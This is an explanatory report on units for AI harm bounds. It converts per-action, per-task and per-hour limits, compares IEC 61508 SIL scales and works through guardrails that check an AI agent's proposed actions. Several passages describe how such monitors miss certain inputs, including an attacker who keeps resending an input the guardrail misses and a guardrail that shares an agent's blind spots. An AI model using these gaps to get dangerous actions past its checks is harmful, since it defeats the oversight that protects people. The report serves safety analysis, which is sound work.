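# Units for AI harm bounds: per action, per task, per episode or per hour of operation

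## What a harm bound counts, and how to convert between units

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability or rate of a specified harmful event, such as a death, a leak of medical records or an unauthorised payment. Every harm bound has a unit of exposure, which is the amount of activity the limit covers, such as one flight or one year of operation. Engineers have stated such limits for aircraft, reactors and industrial controls for decades. Researchers now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act without a person approving each step, but the unit for these systems is far less settled. One AI model can take thousands of actions an hour and run in thousands of copies at once, so a tiny probability of harm per action may still mean daily harm across all its copies.

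The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, runs a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, gave a sample specification for an AI controller. Put into words, it reads:

P(the AI controller harms someone whom inaction would have left unharmed) < 10⁻⁴

The probability ranges over everything the modeller does not know about the world. For each way those unknowns could turn out, the modeller compares a history in which the controller acts with one in which it does nothing, and counts a failure if at least one person is harmed in the first history but not in the second.

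The limit of one in ten thousand applies to a whole modelled history, but Dalrymple does not fix how long a history lasts. He defines specifications as statements about trajectories, meaning the successive states of the modelled system. His general template limits the chance that some condition holds at a time t₁ if another condition held at an earlier time t₀, without fixing either time. A later 2024 text of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* describes the guarantees as "finite-horizon", so the trajectory must end, but the horizon could be one second or one year.

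The horizon also changes what counts as harm. One application Dalrymple suggests is balancing an electricity grid. A grid controller that does nothing for a second probably harms nobody, but a week of inaction could leave a region without power. Over a week, the formula therefore leaves out any harm from the AI that the same people would have suffered in the blackout anyway.

Dalrymple similarly switches units when he contrasts his approach with current testing. Evaluators today estimate what share of a model's answers to a fixed set of questions is unsafe, and release the model if the share is at most p%. He would prefer a proof that, from every plausible starting condition, at most p% of trajectories are unsafe. He uses p for both limits, although one trajectory may contain any number of answers.

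### Guaranteed safe AI and its units

ARIA's programme is one of a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, a name introduced in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). These approaches use three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a probability bound that outsiders can audit.

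In the formal definition, a safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its next action. The definition doesn't set a unit for this number. It could be per hour, per task or per year, depending on the stretch of activity that the specification and the world model describe, so two teams could each verify a system to 10⁻⁴ and have proved quite different things.

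Dalrymple and colleagues use a different unit in each of their examples. They suggest that society could mandate a limit on the yearly frequency of adverse events of a given size, which they call a societal risk curve. For an autonomous car, they infer a failure rate per mile from a million miles of driving in which the test driver never had to intervene. For bridges, they use a collapse rate per decade. About 25% of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after the theory improved. For errors in the world model, they use a probability per step. A yearly frequency covers everyone's exposure to a technology, whereas a per-mile rate describes one car and doesn't account for how many cars there are or how far they drive.

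ARIA has since moved money within the programme from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and verification. But the May 2026 version of Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* still describes an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, without giving a unit.

### Units for systems that act

An action is one output of an AI system that takes effect outside it, such as a command to a machine or a tool call, in which the model has another program do something. Reasoning that no person or system acts on is not an action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal to price the risks of AI agents much as an insurer would, uses a narrower definition. It counts only actions with a side effect that the software running the agent cannot undo by itself, so sending an email counts but reading a file does not. Because fewer actions qualify, the same limit per action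 permits less total harm. The proposal also mixes units, since it assigns risk and price to each action but states its guarantee for the whole path of a run.

A task is a piece of work with a stated goal, made up of one or more actions. An episode is one continuous run of a system from start to stop or reset, and may include one or more tasks. Many researchers call this a trajectory.

Other units measure running time. An instance is one running copy of a model, and an instance-hour is one instance running for one hour of clock time, however much it does in that hour. The fleet is all the instances of one model in operation, and a fleet-hour or fleet-year is everything the fleet does in an hour or a year. The amount of activity in either depends on the number of instances. If an operator doubles that number, a fleet-year contains twice as much activity, and a limit per fleet-year becomes twice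 as hard to meet even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose an operator runs a fleet of 10,000 instances around the clock, each instance takes 1,000 actions an hour, and a task takes 50 actions. Each instance then completes 20 tasks an hour. The whole fleet completes 200,000 tasks an hour and takes ten million actions an hour, or about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ actions a year.

### Probability, expected number and rate

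A limit also has to specify which quantity it restricts. The probability of at least one event lies between 0 and 1 and ignores how many events occur. ARIA's sample specification limits this kind of probability, so a trajectory in which the controller harms a hundred people counts the same as one in which it harms one person. The expected number of events is the average count over many repetitions of the same activity, and it can exceed 1. A rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, usually time. Its numerical value changes with the time unit, whereas a probability stays the same when the period it covers is restated in other units. One event per thousand hours is the same rate as 8.76 events per year, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1.

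When harm is rare, the expected number of harmful events and the probability of at least one are nearly equal, so people use them interchangeably. They differ when events are frequent or clustered. A fleet that causes ten unrelated harmful events in a typical hour has an expected number of 10 per hour and is almost certain to cause at least one. Another fleet might cause none in 99 hours out of 100 and a thousand in the remaining hour, because all its instances run the same model and make the same mistake. Its expected number is also 10 per hour, but its probability of at least one event in an hour is 1%.

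Expected numbers are convenient because they can be added even when the events depend on each other. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when a tool-using agent should carry out a proposed action, uses this property. It multiplies the probability that an action is wrong by a score between 0 and 1 for how bad the consequences would be, and keeps a running total of these products over the agent's committed actions. The total is an expected loss, so a severe but unlikely error can add the same amount to it as a mild but likely one. The total therefore does not directly give the probability of a severe error.

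### Converting from small units to large ones

The most general conversion is the union bound. If each of n actions has a probability of at most p of causing harm, then

P(at least one harmful action) ≤ np

Adding the separate probabilities counts any overlap between the events more than once, so the sum can overstate the true probability but never understate it. The result holds even if the actions are not independent, but p must hold for every action as it occurs in real use, including the fortieth action of a task that has already gone wrong. The number n must also be an upper limit on the number of actions, unless p holds for each action whatever happened before it. In that case n can be an average, because the expected number of harmful actions is at most p times the average number of actions.

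Several recent designs for AI agents use this sum. *Raven* (2026), a framework for combining agents, limits the chance that each operation in a plan fails, given that all earlier operations succeeded. The chance that the plan fails somewhere is at most the sum of these limits. This sum covers only the execution of a valid plan, so *Raven* adds a separate term for the chance that the system never finds one. Making individual steps more reliable does not reduce that term.

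If harmful actions are independent of one another and each has probability p, the exact figure is

P(at least one harmful action) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small np, this is almost the same as the union bound. With p at 10⁻⁶ and 50 actions, the union bound gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent formula gives 4.9999 × 10⁻⁵. At a million actions, the union bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, while the independent formula gives 63%. Independence is hard to defend across many outputs of one model, and assuming it barely lowers the figure in the range where anyone would want to operate. Strong dependence can make the probability of at least one harmful action far lower. If the harmful actions always occur together, that probability is only p, whatever n is, though the expected number remains np.

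Dalrymple and colleagues use the product form for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that no error has yet occurred. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε. With ε = 1% and n = 100, the product form gives a guarantee of about 37%. But a world model that errs at exactly one of the hundred steps, with each step equally likely, also has a 1% chance of error at every step, and it never completes all hundred without one.

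For continuous operation the corresponding formula uses a rate r and a length of time t:

P(at least one event in time t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

The formula 1 − e^(−rt) follows from the independent case when time is divided into ever shorter intervals, each with its own small chance of an event. It assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an event in the next moment, given none so far, is the same in the first minute as in the thousandth hour. At 10⁻³ per hour, the formula gives 0.09995% for one hour and 99.98% for a year of continuous running. If the hazard changes over time, the total hazard over the period replaces rt.

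Real runs also end, and an agent that has finished its work can do no more harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) handles this by setting the hazard of a harmful outcome against everything that can end a run. Let e be the chance at each step that the run ends in the harmful outcome, and h the chance that it ends for any reason. With both constant, the probability of the harmful outcome within K steps is

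(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

This never exceeds e/h, however many steps the operator allows. If e is 10⁻⁶ and h is 0.02, runs last 50 steps on average and the ceiling is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the union bound for a run of exactly 50 actions. An operator who wanted to keep the probability to 10⁻⁵ would have to stop every run after 11 steps. The calculation fails if the hazards change with the step limit, for instance because an agent takes more risks as it nears the limit, so the paper calls its formula a bound conditional on the model, "not a guarantee".

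### The example fleet, forwards and backwards

The table applies the union bound and expected numbers to the fleet of 10,000 instances. The middle column starts from a limit of 10⁻⁶ per action. The right-hand column starts from a target of one harmful event in ten years for the whole fleet and divides it equally among all actions.

| Unit of exposure | Actions in it | From 10⁻⁶ per action | From one fleet event in ten years |
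|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Task | 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Instance-hour | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Fleet-hour | 10⁷ | 10 expected events | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fleet-year | 8.8 × 10¹⁰ | 87,600 expected events | 0.1 expected events |

Few human workers would meet a standard of one error in a million actions. That limit gives a customer with a single task a risk of at most one in 20,000, but it allows ten harmful events an hour across the operator's whole service. Reducing that to one event in ten years requires lowering the limit per action by a factor of nearly a million, to about 10⁻¹². This rate is an average, and if it is constant, the chance of at least one event is 63% in any given ten years and about 10% in any given year.

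ARIA gives a figure of 10⁻⁴ without stating the unit, and the amount of harm it allows depends heavily on that unit. If a trajectory is one task, the example fleet can have 20 harmful trajectories an hour and still comply. If it is one instance-hour, the fleet can have one an hour. If it is a fleet-year, harm can occur in one year out of ten thousand. The strictest and loosest readings differ by a factor of about 1.75 billion, the number of tasks the fleet completes in a year.

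Converting a per-task limit into a per-action limit takes more care than the reverse. With 50 actions per task, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per action guarantees 5 × 10⁻⁵ per task. The converse does not hold, because all the risk may sit in one action, such as the payment at the end of a purchase, and that action could then have a probability of harm as high as 5 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the per-task limit by n gives a per-action limit that is sufficient if every action meets it, but doesn't show how the risk is actually distributed. Equal limits are also often stricter than necessary. If only one action in 50 can do harm, each of those actions may carry a risk of 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ and the fleet will still meet its ten-year target.

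*CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating and monitoring AI risk over time, divides a total failure probability δ evenly among three components of risk and T future steps, so each component is allowed δ/(3T) at each step. The paper recommends equal shares only where there is no principled reason to favor one component or step over another. It also subtracts a margin for error in the risk estimates, and this margin may not exceed the allowance, so smaller units require more accurate estimates. For an instance-hour of 1,000 steps with a total of 10⁻³, the allowance is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the error in each step's risk estimate can be no larger than that.

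### Units in other fields

Transport statisticians have the longest experience of choosing between units, and their figures show that the choice can reverse a ranking. The table gives deaths in 1999 by mode of travel. The per-journey figures come from a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament (Hansard, 2002), and the per-kilometre figures come from *Safe as houses*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*.

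| Mode | Deaths per 100 million journeys | Deaths per billion passenger-km |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 2 | 0.9 |
| Water | 2 | 0.3 |
| Car | 4 | 2.8 |
| On foot | 4 | 49 |
| Air | 6 | 0.02 |
| Pedal cycle | 16 | 41 |
| Motorcycle | 174 | 112 |

Per kilometre, flying was by far the safest of the seven modes. Per journey, it was more dangerous than taking the train, driving or walking. Air deaths fluctuate a lot, though (the rate per journey was 0 in 1998 and 4 in 2000), and averaged over the three years flying was slightly safer than driving but still more dangerous than rail. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) put air travel in the European Union at a tenth of the car's death rate per kilometre, but at 36.5 deaths per 100 million hours against 30 for the car. Deaths per hour are deaths per kilometre multiplied by speed, and aircraft are much faster than cars. Walking is slow, so it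 compares better with driving per hour than per kilometre. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) found that deaths per hour among walkers, cyclists and drivers in England differed only about threefold.

The best unit for a comparison depends on what is fixed for the person deciding and on when during the activity the danger arises. Plus recommends deaths per mile to someone who must get from London to Edinburgh, and deaths per hour to someone who wants to travel for three hours by any means. Most air crashes happen around take-off and landing, which occur once per flight whatever its length, so a rate per kilometre makes short flights look safer than they are. ETSC's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* (2003) concluded that a high-speed train is safer than a plane for trips under 600 kilometres, although the two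 had the same average risk per kilometre.

Regulators and standards bodies also choose units to suit the activity. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the expected number of public casualties per rocket launch. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists targets of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and, in the UK, 10⁻⁷ per year for a reactor accident that could kill more than 100 people. Aviation uses the flight hour. Developers usually state an AI component's error rate per input, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with these targets. An image classifier with an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per image, processing 30 images a second, errs about once in a thousand driving hours. To meet the road-vehicle target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the car's other subsystems would have to catch all but one in 100,000 of those errors.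 IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has two scales, one in failures per use for equipment that seldom has to act and one in failures per hour for equipment that works continuously.

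## Failure on demand and failure per hour in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep other equipment safe, such as a circuit that opens a relief valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each such protective job is called a safety function. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level has two targets, one for failures per use and one for failures per hour.

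The current edition is the second (IEC, 2010). The final vote on the third edition's Part 1, which contains the targets, closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition is unlikely to change the units, since the draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both sets of targets.

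### Three modes and two scales

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, distinguish three modes of operation by how often demands occur. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the IEC 61511 definitions. In low demand mode, the function acts only when something goes wrong, which happens no more than once a year. High demand mode is the same except that demands come more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

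An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant typically works in low demand mode. Safety functions in factory machinery work in high demand or continuous mode, and railway signals and switches work in continuous mode. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* why these modes need different measures. A shutdown system can be broken for months without anyone noticing, and it does no harm until the plant needs it, so engineers want to know how likely it is to be broken when a demand arrives. They need to know how often faults occur in a function that acts constantly, because a fault there can lead to an accident almost at once.

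| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

PFDavg is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand occurs. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The abbreviation once stood for "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a phrase IEC has since dropped. PFH differs from a hazard rate because it counts every failure in a period, including those after a repair, and is not conditional on the function having survived until then.

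The lower ends of the SIL 4 ranges limit what an engineer may claim. The standard doesn't accept a claim better than 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single system, and IEC describes these figures as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on applying the standard to software, points out that a literal reader would wrongly think a SIL 4 function has to fail at least once in 100,000 demands.

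The two scales agree at a demand rate of one per 10,000 hours, which is a little less than once a year. The upper limits for SIL 1 are one failure in ten demands on one scale and one failure in 100,000 hours on the other. A function that fails one demand in ten and faces one demand every 10,000 hours meets both limits exactly. The same holds at every other level. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, a chip maker's guide for product developers, notes this agreement, which makes once a year a natural place to switch scales. But the agreement comes from multiplying a failure probability by a demand rate, which is accurate only when demands are rare compared with tests.

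### From a hidden fault to an accident

This example uses a safety function with a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, with no backup. Hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate of L per hour. Technicians test the channel every T hours and repair any fault they find. Tests and repairs are assumed to take no time, which keeps the algebra simple.

At a time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is 1 − exp(−Lt), which is close to Lt when Lt is small. It rises from zero just after a test to about LT just before the next one, then drops back to zero. The average over the whole interval is half the peak:

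PFDavg ≈ LT/2

To find the rate of accidents, suppose that demands arrive at random at an average rate of d per hour. The first demand that the channel fails to meet causes an accident and exposes the fault, and technicians then repair it. A fault that arises u hours before the next test causes an accident if at least one demand arrives in those u hours, which has probability 1 − exp(−du). When LT is small, a fault is about equally likely to arise at any moment in the interval, so the probability that it causes an accident is the average of this expression over all values of u from 0 to T. Multiplying that average by the rate of faults gives the rate of hazardous events:

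rate of hazardous events ≈ L × [1 − (1 − exp(−dT))/(dT)]

When demands are rare, so that dT is much less than 1, the square bracket is close to dT/2 and the rate is close to d × LT/2, or d × PFDavg. When demands are frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and the rate approaches L. A demand then occurs after almost every fault before a technician finds it, but each fault causes only one accident, so accidents cannot happen more often than faults. Lundteigen and Rausand also give the product for low demand functions and the PFH as a ceiling for high demand ones. Analog Devices cites a different formula from an IEC technical report, L × (1 − exp(−dT/2)), which has the same two limits. With one demand per test interval, it gives 0.39L and the formula above gives 0.37L.

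If L is 10⁻⁶ per hour and T is 8,760 hours (one year), PFDavg is 0.00438. The table compares the simple product with the full formula.

| Demands per year | d × PFDavg, per hour | Full formula, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At one demand every ten years, the product overstates the accident rate by about 3%, and both calculations give roughly one accident every 2,300 years. At 100 demands a year, the product gives one accident every 2.3 years and the full formula gives one every 115 years, so the product overstates the rate about fiftyfold.

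The same channel also has a different SIL on each scale. Its PFDavg of 0.00438 is in the SIL 2 range, but its PFH of 10⁻⁶ is only in the SIL 1 range.

The ceiling at L depends on someone noticing the first failure, and people may not notice a leak of medical records as they would an explosion. If nobody notices, the fault remains until the next test, and every demand until then fails too. At 100 demands a year, a typical fault would then cause about 50 failed demands, and the expected number of failed demands would be d × PFDavg after all.

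### Criticism of the once-a-year line

Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, called the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". Each demand also works as a test, because it shows whether the function responds. More frequent demands therefore shorten the time a failure goes unnoticed, which lowers the average PFD. By this reasoning, the average for the channel above falls from 0.0044 to about 0.00009 at 100 demands a year. Hokstad proposed using either a more general PFD that accounts for the demand rate or the rate of hazardous events for both low and high demand functions, and keeping PFH mainly for continuous operation.

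The formula also shows why a fixed number of demands per year is a poor dividing line. The average number of demands per test interval, dT, determines the error in the simple product. A function with one demand a year and a test every ten years counts as low demand under the current definition, yet multiplying its PFDavg by its demand rate overstates the accident rate more than fivefold.

An earlier version of the rule took testing into account. Electropedia's *mode of operation (SIL)*, an entry in IEC's online dictionary, preserves the older wording, under which a low demand function could have no more than one demand a year and no more than two per proof test. At two demands per test interval, d × PFDavg equals L. The smaller of these two figures is never more than about 1.8 times the true rate. Lundteigen and colleagues trace the second condition to the 1998 edition and consider it outdated.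 They interpret it as requiring two tests for every demand, but its wording requires only one test for every two demands.

Lundteigen and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the research institute SINTEF, point out that engineers in the process industries still have to choose between PFD and PFH for high demand functions, because IEC 61511 allows either and gives no guidance on which to use. They illustrate the consequences with a drum that collects gas before it goes to a flare. When the pressure gets too high, an electronic safety function opens the outlet. If it fails, a mechanical device opens the outlet at a slightly higher pressure. Demands arise two to five times a year, and the plant tolerates the outlet staying shut at most once in 10,000 years. The figures imply that the mechanical device fails once in 100 demands.

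The electronic function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) at two demands a year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) at 20. The example equipment has a total fault rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so technicians would have to test it 3.6 times a year at the lower demand rate and 36 times a year at the higher one. If the plant tolerated only one failure in 100,000 years, 20 demands a year would require 359 tests a year. The paper rejects this as unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the equipment.

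With PFH, the requirement doesn't depend on the demand rate. The electronic function is allowed to fail once in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. The example equipment fails nearly four times as often, and extra tests wouldn't lower the calculated PFH, because the formula for a single channel doesn't include the test interval. So using PFD leads to impractical testing, while using PFH leads to better hardware. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to demands as tests and call for an industry guideline on how to do it. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) prefers PFH for high demand functions, arguing that PFD can lead to over-engineering.

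The choice of mode can also affect the design. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function may have a single channel in low demand mode, but in high demand or continuous mode it must keep working after one hardware fault, which usually requires a second channel.

### Guardrails that miss certain inputs

A guardrail checks an AI system's proposed actions and blocks those whose estimated risk is too high. It has the same role as a shutdown system, so PFDavg looks like a suitable measure for it. A demand on the guardrail is a proposed action that it ought to block. Most proposed actions are harmless, so most of the guardrail's checks are not demands.

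The ceiling on the accident rate, however, depends on the fault persisting until someone finds it. A stuck valve fails on every demand, so the first failed demand exposes it and one repair removes it. A learned guardrail, one trained on examples, can be in working order and still misjudge certain inputs. It fails whenever a demand falls among those inputs and works correctly otherwise. A long series of correct responses therefore does not rule out a miss on the next demand, and restarting the guardrail does not change which inputs it misjudges.

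If a fraction m of demands fall among the missed inputs, the rate of hazardous events is d × m, which keeps growing with the demand rate d.

Suppose a guardrail misses one dangerous action in 10,000, so m is 10⁻⁴. As a PFDavg, this would be within SIL 3. But if an AI system proposes 60 dangerous actions an hour, 6 × 10⁻³ get through per hour, or about one a week, which is 600 times the upper limit for SIL 1 on the PFH scale. The table compares this guardrail with hardware that has a PFDavg of 10⁻⁴, a yearly test and a fault rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

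| Demands | Hardware with persistent faults, events per hour | Guardrail that misses certain inputs, events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 per year | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 per year | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 per hour | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 60 per hour | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻³ |

When demands are rare, the two are almost equally safe. At 60 demands an hour, the guardrail lets through about 260,000 times as many hazardous events. To stay below the SIL 1 limit, it could face no more than one demand every ten hours. At 60 demands an hour, it would have to miss fewer than one dangerous action in six million, which is one-sixtieth of the lowest failure probability that IEC 61508 accepts for a single low demand system.

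Analog Devices multiplies PFD by the demand rate to show that PFD is useless for safety functions that face frequent demands. At one demand an hour, a SIL 1 function would let through an accident about once a shift. This calculation is correct for a guardrail that misses one dangerous action in ten, but it greatly exaggerates the danger for hardware with persistent faults, as the full formula shows.

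An operator can restore a ceiling on the accident rate by shutting the AI system down after the first miss and restarting it only once developers have corrected the guardrail. Accidents can then occur at most once per cycle of shutdown and correction. As with hardware, someone must notice the miss. The correction must also work for other inputs of the same kind, not just the one that caused the accident.

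Safety monitors with explicit rules can also miss failures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that raises a warning when the output of a pedestrian-detection neural network breaks a formal rule. Under difficult conditions, such as glare, the network failed to meet its safety requirement in 31 of 100 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the monitor's specification. A routine test of whether the monitor follows its specification would therefore find nothing wrong. Two misses in 31 is a rate of about 6%, which would be within SIL 1 as a PFDavg, but at one demand an hour it would mean a miss roughly every 16 hours.

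A miss probability may not count as a PFDavg. IEC defines PFDavg as average unavailability, the share of time in which the function cannot perform. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software which responds wrongly is still available. If the software restarts between demands, its PFDavg is zero however often it responds wrongly, so the chapter concludes that a miss probability and a PFDavg cannot strictly be compared.

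But IEC's notes to the definition, which the chapter reproduces, also include failures that demands themselves cause. These depend on the number of demands and not on time. Tests cannot detect them, and engineers have to add them to the calculation. A guardrail's misses fit this description reasonably well. A guardrail can also stop working altogether, for instance because of a crash or a wrong setting, so a fuller calculation adds the two kinds of failure:

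PFDavg ≈ LT/2 + m

rate of hazardous events ≈ L × [1 − (1 − exp(−dT))/(dT)] + dm

With L at 10⁻⁶ per hour and m at 10⁻⁴, misses cause more accidents than persistent faults when demands come more often than about once every 100 hours. Better servers and more frequent checks that the guardrail is running reduce only the accidents from persistent faults.

### Systematic failures and probability

IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, occur at unpredictable times. Systematic failures come from a mistake in design or specification and recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard classes all software failures as systematic.

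Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses this distinction to argue against applying hardware reliability methods to AI. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component breaks down and use that to predict future breakdowns. Khlaaf considers such measurements infeasible for software and unhelpful for finding the design flaws that cause its failures. Developers of conventional software instead normally earn a SIL by following development techniques that become more rigorous at each level. IEC's draft similarly says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it lets developers claim the target figure if they meet all the standard's requirements.

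Khlaaf argues that AI systems mostly cannot use this route. Static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing give engineers confidence in ordinary software, but they do not carry over well to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Guaranteed safe AI is partly an attempt to overcome this difficulty.

It doesn't follow that probabilities have no place. A program that fails on a given input always fails on that input, but the inputs themselves may arrive at random, and then so do the failures. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes this argument for software in general. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes it for learned models that no longer change after training. Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines such a model's probability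 of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x on which the model is wrong

Khlaaf's objection is therefore strong against giving a model a failure rate per hour, as if it were a machine part, but weaker against giving it a probability of failure per demand for a stated mix of demands. The value of m depends heavily on that mix. The same guardrail has a different m in a hospital than in a bank, and its m is close to 1 for an attacker who has found an input it misses and keeps sending that input.

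The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably cover only some AI systems. IEC applies its draft to software in technology class I, and to class II with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate document. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that existing techniques are adequate for developing and reviewing class I, only partly adequate for class II and inadequate for class III. It also says that ISO/IEC TS 22440 is still under development. IEC notes that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore correctly advertise a SIL 3 processor for running a guardrail even if no standard covers the guardrail's misses.

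*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that standards similar to SILs could make safety arguments clearer for developers of advanced general-purpose models, though it acknowledges long-standing reservations about SILs. It describes developers' own scales, such as AI Safety Levels, as a possible precedent. Those scales classify models by their dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. To function as SILs, they would also need to specify a failure probability or rate and its unit.

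### Guardrails and AI controllers

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function guards it. The two arrangements need different units. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. A control system regulates filling and can itself cause an overflow, for instance by opening a valve at the wrong time. A separate safety function is meant to prevent the overflow. PFDavg suits the safety function if it seldom has to act and operates independently of the control system.

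The control system has no demands in this sense, because it is always acting and its own output can be the hazard. A railway signal that shows green when it should show red also creates the danger directly, so Rausand and Lundteigen count its failures per hour in *Calculation of PFH*. An AI agent that makes payments or steers a vehicle is in the same category. PFDavg has no meaning for it, and its harm bound has to use actions, running time or some other measure of its own activity.

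*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, mixes the two kinds of measure. It compares the typical target accuracy of AI models, 80–99%, with railway limits on failures per hour, which for SIL 4 are below 10⁻⁸, and concludes that AI falls short. The conclusion is very likely right for SIL 4, but converting accuracy into failures per hour requires a demand rate. If there is one obstacle on the track every 10,000 hours, a detector that finds 99% of obstacles would miss one per million hours, which is within SIL 1. With one obstacle an hour, the same detector would miss one every 100 hours.

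Designers can avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* takes this approach. Its AI predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and informs human operators, while a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently. The shutdown system can then have an ordinary PFDavg.

A guardrail can also cause harm by blocking an action it should have allowed. PFDavg doesn't include these false alarms, which engineers count separately as spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff then have to direct trains by hand, and may let two trains onto the same section of track. A guardrail that wrongly blocks an AI controller's command to stop a machine creates the danger itself, so its harm bound needs to count these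 errors too.

When a guardrail checks an AI controller, the demand rate depends on how often the controller proposes dangerous actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions an hour and one in 100,000 is dangerous. The guardrail faces one demand every 100 hours, and with a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ it lets through one dangerous action per million hours. If a new version of the agent proposes dangerous actions 100 times as often, the guardrail lets them through 100 times as often, even if its miss probability is unchanged.

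This calculation assumes that the guardrail's tested miss probability holds for the dangerous actions this agent proposes. If the guardrail and the agent use the same underlying model, they may share misunderstandings, which is a form of common-cause failure. Suppose that 1% of the agent's dangerous proposals come from a misunderstanding that the guardrail shares. The guardrail misses all of these, so at least one dangerous action gets through every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the rate calculated from its tested miss probability.

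## Aviation's targets per flight hour and per flight

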